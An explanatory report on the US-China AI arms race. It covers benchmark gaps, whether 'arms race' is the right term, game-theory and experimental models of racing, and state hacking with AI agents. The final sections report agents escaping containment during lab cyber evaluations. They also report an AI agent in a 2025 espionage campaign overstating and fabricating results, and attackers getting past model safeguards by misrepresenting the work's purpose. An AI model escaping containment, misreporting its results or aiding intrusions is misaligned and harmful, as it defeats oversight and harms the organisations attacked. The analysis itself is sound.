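# The AI arms race: how states and companies use AI for surveillance, hacking, manipulation and military advantage

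## What is the AI arms race, and who is in it?

The AI arms race is the competition among governments and companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in commerce, espionage, propaganda or war before their rivals do. The United States and China lead it. In an ordinary arms race, each side builds up a capability mainly because its rival does. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union did it with nuclear weapons after the Second. Scholars dispute whether the competition in AI is an arms race in this sense, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of it they examine.

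Most of the competition concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These are mainly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, reason and produce computer code. Their makers usually keep the trained parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once the weights are released, neither the company nor its government can cut off a user they come to distrust. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. With these tools, an agent can attempt a computer break-in that a chatbot could only explain.

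### Two contests and their players

Two contests run side by side. States compete for military and economic advantage, and companies compete for customers, investors and researchers.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American laboratories that began as model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four older technology firms that joined them (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia), but sees the frontier as a contest among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China has dozens of contenders. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei maintain families of models, as do Moonshot AI, DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund's side project) and Z.ai (a spin-off from Tsinghua University). Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that this spread protects China, since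 the country could still compete if one or two firms blundered. The American leaders mostly sell access to closed models, while China is a major force in open-weight ones.

The two contests reinforce each other. American companies tell their government that regulation would let China win, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this message through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Politicians have taken up the argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in May 2025 by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and to spare developers European-style rules.

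The AI arms race involves more than two superpowers. It is multipolar, meaning that it has several independent centres of power and none can dictate to the others. Some are companies, which have their own reasons to speed up or slow down, and others are smaller states. Britain runs a government institute that tests frontier models, and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Russia, Iran, North Korea and Israel have no company at the frontier, but their governments can spy, hack or fight with models built by others, and open-weight models make this easier. An agreement between two governments would therefore leave out many of the competitors.

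These smaller powers have limited independence. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge points out that every country's digital infrastructure needs traded components, and that countries depend on companies based overseas for data, models and applications. "Multipolar" describes the use of AI better than the building of frontier models, in which two countries are far ahead of the rest.

### How far China trails

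One way to measure how far an AI model lags is to count the days since a rival first reached the same score on a set of standard tests, or benchmarks. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the best downloadable model now comes from China.

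Other estimates of the gap are longer. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its own index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Both figures are broadly compatible with Raschka's three months, because Epoch AI's is an average over several years and CAISI's predates Moonshot's strong releases in the second half of 2026.

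The gap between the top American and Chinese models looks small when their scores are compared directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent. But a small difference in score can represent months of work. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8 percent below the leader and is three months behind it. Stanford HAI also warns that AI progress is outpacing the tests.

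The gap also varies by skill, which matters for espionage and war. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. Kimi K3 did worse at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). British and American government testers had models attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The results are preliminary, and the testers had switched off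 the American models' safeguards to see the most they could do.

These comparisons cover only released models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a ranking of open-weight models leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are not public. Given these limits, roughly three months seems the best estimate of China's lag in general ability in late 2026, with a larger lag in hacking as of the summer. China has come this close with far less private investment. The Next Web puts private AI investment at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, though these figures exclude any spending by the Chinese state.

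### How the rivalry grew

In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Both declarations open *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By the time it appeared, more than a dozen governments, including the United States, had announced national AI programmes.

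In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China, treating the hardware as a strategic asset before most people had used a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and companies began racing for a mass market.

Many Americans assumed that the restrictions and a head start would keep China well behind. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, four months after OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that the approach worked. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Gul. That July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

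In the summer of 2026, AI agents that nobody had told to leave their test environments carried out hacks. Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, published by CNAS, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents began in the companies' own tests and involved no enemy state.

### Is "arms race" the right name?

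Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that the competition over AI is not an arms race. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology that every industry can adopt, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than as a weapon. Over the long run, he argues, the larger advantage may come from a more productive economy. He cites industrialisation as a precedent. China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790, but by 1900 its share was 6 percent and Europe's was 62 percent. Europe's military dominance followed its industrial growth.

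Scharre also tests the idea of an AI arms race against military spending, using a definition Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic pressures. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Scharre allows that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capability and interdependence, but says they don't meet the one on spending. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre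 put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", won by the military whose organisation can absorb the technology.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests autonomous systems, rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 3.6 percent of the total.

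This does not refute Scharre. Officials said the money would cover "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", according to DefenseScoop (2026), so much of it would buy things other than AI. It was also only a request, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the bulk of the group's funding depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress. Without the $350 billion the Pentagon sought through that procedure, the overall increase shrinks to about 9 percent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. His test also requires increases in two countries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that figure is too old to show whether China's spending has jumped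 as well.

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race". They write that AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended on the Moon, and that a leader's discoveries leak. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. They concede that some technological leads, such as the one in stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades. They also doubt that an AI able to improve itself could make a lead permanent, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. These are stronger objections to picturing AI as a sprint with one winner than to calling it an arms race, since the naval and nuclear arms races had no finish line either.

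Another objection is that talk of a race can itself do harm. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the narrative alone, as well as a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. Arbel and Tokson describe a cycle in which a government that believes in the race invests more, its rival sees the investment as a threat and responds, and each round seems to prove that the race was real. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Scharre also prefers that term to "arms race". Still, the narrative can be both dangerous and true, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy.

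Those who keep the term can reply that the rivals now cite each other's AI as the reason for their own programmes. There is plenty of American evidence for this, much of it collected by Arbel and Tokson. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The Chinese evidence is thinner and older. Gregory Allen of CNAS reported in February 2019 that Chinese military officials wanted commercial AI to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers". Stated reasons are also limited evidence of motive, because a foreign rival is a convenient argument for anyone who wants a bigger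 budget or lighter regulation.

The military contest comes closest to the definition, especially the push to automate decisions. If one side's weapons react faster than a human can, the other side has to automate to keep up. Scharre himself accepts the phrase "arms race in speed" for this, using a looser definition borrowed from biology. Rivalry is not the only motive, though. When Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, presented the drone request, he argued that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", which would be a reason to buy them even if China had no AI. The government drive for a national lead in AI also fits the looser definition, at least in Washington, where the Action Plan's first aim is to beat other countries. The contest between companies does not fit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers even without a foreign enemy, and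 most private investment in AI does not buy weapons.

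## Why would rivals race if all of them would be safer going slower?

Rivals can end up in a race that none of them wants. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) traced this to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce an agreement between them. Each state therefore has to protect itself, and doing so can make others less safe, which is known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Germany built its own fleet, which Britain thought could only be meant for an attack.

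Even peaceful states face this problem. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state has to consider what a friendly neighbour might become. Governments also misread each other. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, and so takes any objection as a sign of aggression. When senators asked in 1949 whether the NATO treaty threatened anyone, Secretary of State Dean Acheson quoted a biblical proverb, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." The opposite mistake, failing to recognise an aggressor, can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances that they could satisfy, and Jervis wrote that this policy "helped destroy Europe".

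Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With frontier AI, offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart. The same model can search for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them, and a rival sees only that the model has become more capable.

### Which game are they playing?

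Game theorists model such rivalries with small tables. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to slow AI development for safety or to race. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race while the other slows down.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
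|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Trust alone does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down.

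The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the others with nothing.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to slow down if B does, and races only if it expects B to race. There are two stable outcomes, which game theorists call Nash equilibria, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Either both slow down or both race. Both sides prefer to slow down together, and they end up racing only if each fears that the other will.

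Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

| Chicken | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The worst outcome for everyone is now that both sides race, so A should slow down if it is sure that B will race. Each side therefore has a reason to look as if it will never yield, and disaster follows if both are convincing.

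The right policy depends on which game the rivals are playing. In a stag hunt, reassurance and inspection may be enough, because nobody wants to cheat a partner who is keeping the deal. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing cheating. Repetition can do this. Jervis noted that players who meet many times would each give up the power to cheat if the others did too. Breaking one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because a cheated party then loses little each time. In chicken, a country that says it is willing to hold back encourages its rival to speed up.

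Researchers disagree about which game AI competition resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and brinkmanship as chicken. In one scenario, two states consider a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons. Each does best if it builds the weapons while the other keeps to the limit, and worst if the reverse happens. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, creates a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if so, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*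 (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Much of this disagreement is about the probability of disaster. Suppose a country values winning alone at 100, shared restraint at 60 and disaster at 0. If racing alone carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, it is worth 80 on average, more than restraint, so the country is tempted to cheat. If the risk is 50 percent, racing alone is worth only 50 and the temptation disappears. With the other outcomes in their usual order, the country is in a prisoner's dilemma at the lower risk and a stag hunt at the higher one. Two governments that assess the same technology differently can therefore be in different games, and a government that fears the technology cannot be sure that its rival does too.

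### A race with one winner

Real developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. After that, only the winner's safety level matters, and the project succeeds with probability s or ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

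A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which is how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the most capable team leads the runner-up by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety level according to what the runner-up would do.

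1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D.
2. Having done so, the runner-up would succeed with a probability of about s − D, so the gamble is worth s − D to it.
3. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up gets 1 − e when that happens. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e).
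4. The runner-up holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which is the same as saying that s is no more than D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, capped at 1, which matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution and still wins. The runner-up loses in all these cases, but its willingness to gamble determines how much risk the leader takes.

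Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the leads that might arise. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ, which measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as moving from the bottom of the skill range to the top. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
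|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best team and the next. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

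The paper is best known for its finding about how information affects risk. In its analysis, teams are always safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 42 percent chance of disaster if they know both capabilities and 56 percent if each knows only its own. The abstract's claim that danger grows with what teams know about each other and themselves is therefore too broad.

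Nobody can measure e or μ for the United States and China, or convert China's lag of roughly three months into a value of D, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for the direction of the effects. In it, a shrinking American lead makes the leader less careful, even if nobody's intentions have changed, and lower enmity makes it more careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They add that secrecy can reduce risk in some versions of the model but can also make that trust harder to build.

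### What people do in a race game

Players in these models calculate perfectly, unlike real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which real people played a race for money. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed with one other person.

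In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development earned more whatever the rival did, and it moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of stopping after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

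The cost of unsafe choices came at the end. A winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. If both players stick to one choice throughout, the rules imply these expected earnings:

| Choices over the whole race | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
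|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, racing is the better choice, and two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 or 90 percent, the outcomes fall in the same order as in a stag hunt. But players can also choose to be unsafe in only some rounds. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, that choice carries a risk of less than 7 percent and so is worth about 103, which gives even a player unwilling to race in all nine rounds a good reason to make it.

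After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted in advance that the 90 percent group would be more careful than the 60 percent group and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. After a rival made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of making one in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, in an analysis that also included the player's own last move and position in the race. In a different analysis, planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. Being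 behind was associated with more unsafe play when both players had just played safe, but this was significant only in some versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate linked being behind to less unsafe play.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition increased risk-taking. A setback ruined only the player who suffered it. A disaster that harmed everybody might make people more careful, or less careful if most of the harm fell on others.

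In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), whose team included both designers of the experiment, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model's play also varied much less than people's. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven and Claude Opus 5 showed two. Claude raced almost every time when the risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest.

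These differences are weak evidence of what an AI adviser would tell a government in a real race. Several of the models were small, cheap ones. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, was the only one whose understanding of the game the researchers tested in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to act as the most risk-loving kind of executive instead of the most cautious raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An adviser that took its attitude to risk from whoever wrote its instructions would not restrain a government that had already decided to race.

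### What changes when rivals can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, but real competitors watch each other for years and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, the level of capability that the world can handle, advances at its own speed, g, which is slower than full speed. While the more capable firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

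One way to play is to race at full speed for ever. The other is pacing, which means deliberately limiting development so that safeguards can keep up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, a leader that isn't too far above the safety level stops or slows until its rival catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety. Which of these is stable depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once capability is above the safety level. If that rate is constant, the boundaries are simple:

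| Hazard of disaster | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two boundaries | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower boundary is the profit growth that two firms give up when they slow down together. If the hazard is smaller than that, they lose more by slowing down than they would from the risk. The upper boundary is what a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down even without cooperation. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at nine-tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that waits for it gives up less.

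Between the boundaries, the firms are in something close to a stag hunt. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. The width of this zone is (1 − g)β, so it grows with β, the damage a rival's progress does to a firm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity makes the leader take more risk. Here, a higher β makes pacing stable at lower levels of hazard, because firms gain less from racing side by side. It does not change the hazard above which a leader eases off even against a racing rival.

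Pacing can last if each firm knows that breaking the agreed speed would make the other race from then on. But this threat works only if the other firm notices the cheating. AI companies use their best models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see what a firm has built. During a delay of length L, a cheating firm can build a hidden lead of (1 − g)L. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, track progress inside the companies.

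Information appears to make races safer here but more dangerous in the earlier finding because rivals can do different things with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their competitors are before making a single choice, and a close runner-up learns that taking a risk might be worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a competitor has kept its word and can still respond. Openness about how fast rivals are developing AI should help if they can punish cheating, but publishing a ranking of who is ahead may do harm if they can't.

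Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit for the two firms, not as harm to everyone else, so the firms may race at levels of risk where the public would want them to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but their model has only two competitors, and the firm that is behind never waits.

### How far to trust the models

In both Armstrong and colleagues' model and the experiment, whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no finish line. If a loser can catch up later, losing matters less, so enmity falls and rivals have less reason to skimp on safety. But the lack of a finish line does not prevent a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms earn profits continuously and still race when the hazard is low.

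Perhaps only one side sees superintelligence as a prize to be won. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is much broader. If the paper is right, the United States risks starting the race it fears. However, public statements are poor evidence of what a government funds in secret.

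The models also assume that every player knows the correct odds of disaster, which no government does. Disagreement about the risk could be enough to prevent cooperation, since a country that thinks the danger is small will see little reason to hold back, and its more worried rival will know this. In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference to how people played, even though the rules stated the odds exactly. Better estimates of the danger may therefore change behaviour less than the theory implies.

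In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution slows a team down. Some real precautions do, such as a long test before release. Others improve the product, since an AI agent that ignores its instructions is of little use to a customer or an army. The model can partly allow for this, because a high μ means that cutting corners gains a team little, and the chance of disaster is then low. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a speed that neither firm can change. Real firms do some of the safety research themselves and could speed it up. We can't learn from theory alone how often safety and speed really conflict.

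For states, the weakest assumption seems to be that each player is a single decision-maker. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing games about the development of advanced AI. Some races were between companies alone, some between state-backed companies and some directly between states. In the games, the American government tended to focus on competing with China, while the laboratories focused on building AI quickly. Role-playing shows what participants find plausible, which may not be what governments would do, but the split resembles the one between the American government and AI companies today.

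The harms and benefits of a race fall on different people. A country as a whole may be in a stag hunt, where it does best to hold back if its rival does too, while a company or ministry inside it gains from racing whatever the rival does. Jervis similarly argued that when powerful groups at home, such as the arms industry, value weapons for their own sake, even states that want nothing from each other find it hard to stop racing.

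## How do states use AI to break into computer networks?

States break into foreign computer networks to spy, prepare for sabotage and make money. AI has not changed these aims, but since 2025 AI agents have been able to carry out most of an intrusion while people supervise.

Much of this hacking is espionage. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* that American agencies blame a Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. The group allegedly accessed communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA, says in *Cyber menu 2025* that China's state hackers seek economic, political and military advantage.

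States prepare for sabotage by breaking into systems such as power grids and ports before a conflict and keeping their access. In May 2023 the US government warned that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had penetrated utilities and transport systems in the United States and Guam. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats this as the point when American officials stopped seeing China mainly as a thief of secrets. Western states also carry out sabotage. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it.

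North Korea hacks for money as well as secrets. Its operatives also take jobs at Western companies under false names. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes how they use language models to invent work histories, pass interviews and do the work.

### Automation before AI agents

Hackers were working on a huge scale before AI agents existed. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force describe a group that had been automating its work since 2018. QTFY operated through a company in Nanjing that did business with units of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Some of the group's members had served in the Chinese military. QTFY's scanning system held more than 200 ready-made attacks and processed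 over two million tasks on one day in 2024. In May of that year, the group took data from more than 300 organisations, including American defence contractors, banks and universities.

In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026), an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that human engineers built all this before anyone thought of giving the job to an AI agent. A large number of targets is therefore not evidence that the attackers used AI. But QTFY's tools had limits. In eight of the 23 incidents that the three agencies list as a sample, the group scanned a network and failed to get in. A conventional scanner moves on once it has tried its stock of attacks, while an AI agent can interpret a failure and try something else.

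### The first large campaign run by an AI agent

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. The people running the campaign kept the main decisions:

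| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Approved the move to an attack |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses and tested them | Reviewed the findings and gave permission |
| Moving through the network | Worked out what each stolen login could open | Authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
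| Taking data | Sorted the material by its value to intelligence | Decided what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Nothing |

In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But the 80 to 90 percent figure measures only the AI's share of the effort, and the few minutes of human work included the most important decisions.

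The AI also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by reporting logins that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) called the approach "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful".

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report does not give the evidence for this. The company could see only what the hackers did with Claude, and it has a commercial interest because it promotes Claude for cyber defence. Its account is still unusually direct because it held the records of Claude's activity.

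Groups can also run such campaigns without a state's backing. The security firm Trend Micro describes one that used an AI agent to help it break into six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026. The firm does not link the group to any government.

### Taiwan and the spread of free tools

In July 2026 someone used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security firm Dream found the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attackers ran up to eight agents at once in 12 waves over roughly four days. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then scanned other organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and several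 energy companies, for similar weaknesses.

These agents checked their results better than the AI in the 2025 campaign had. They discarded seven false leads, including one apparent flaw that turned out to be a slow email server. They estimated a 99 percent chance that the compromised accounts would give access to internal systems, and 84 of the 85 did. In both campaigns the attackers got past the models' safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

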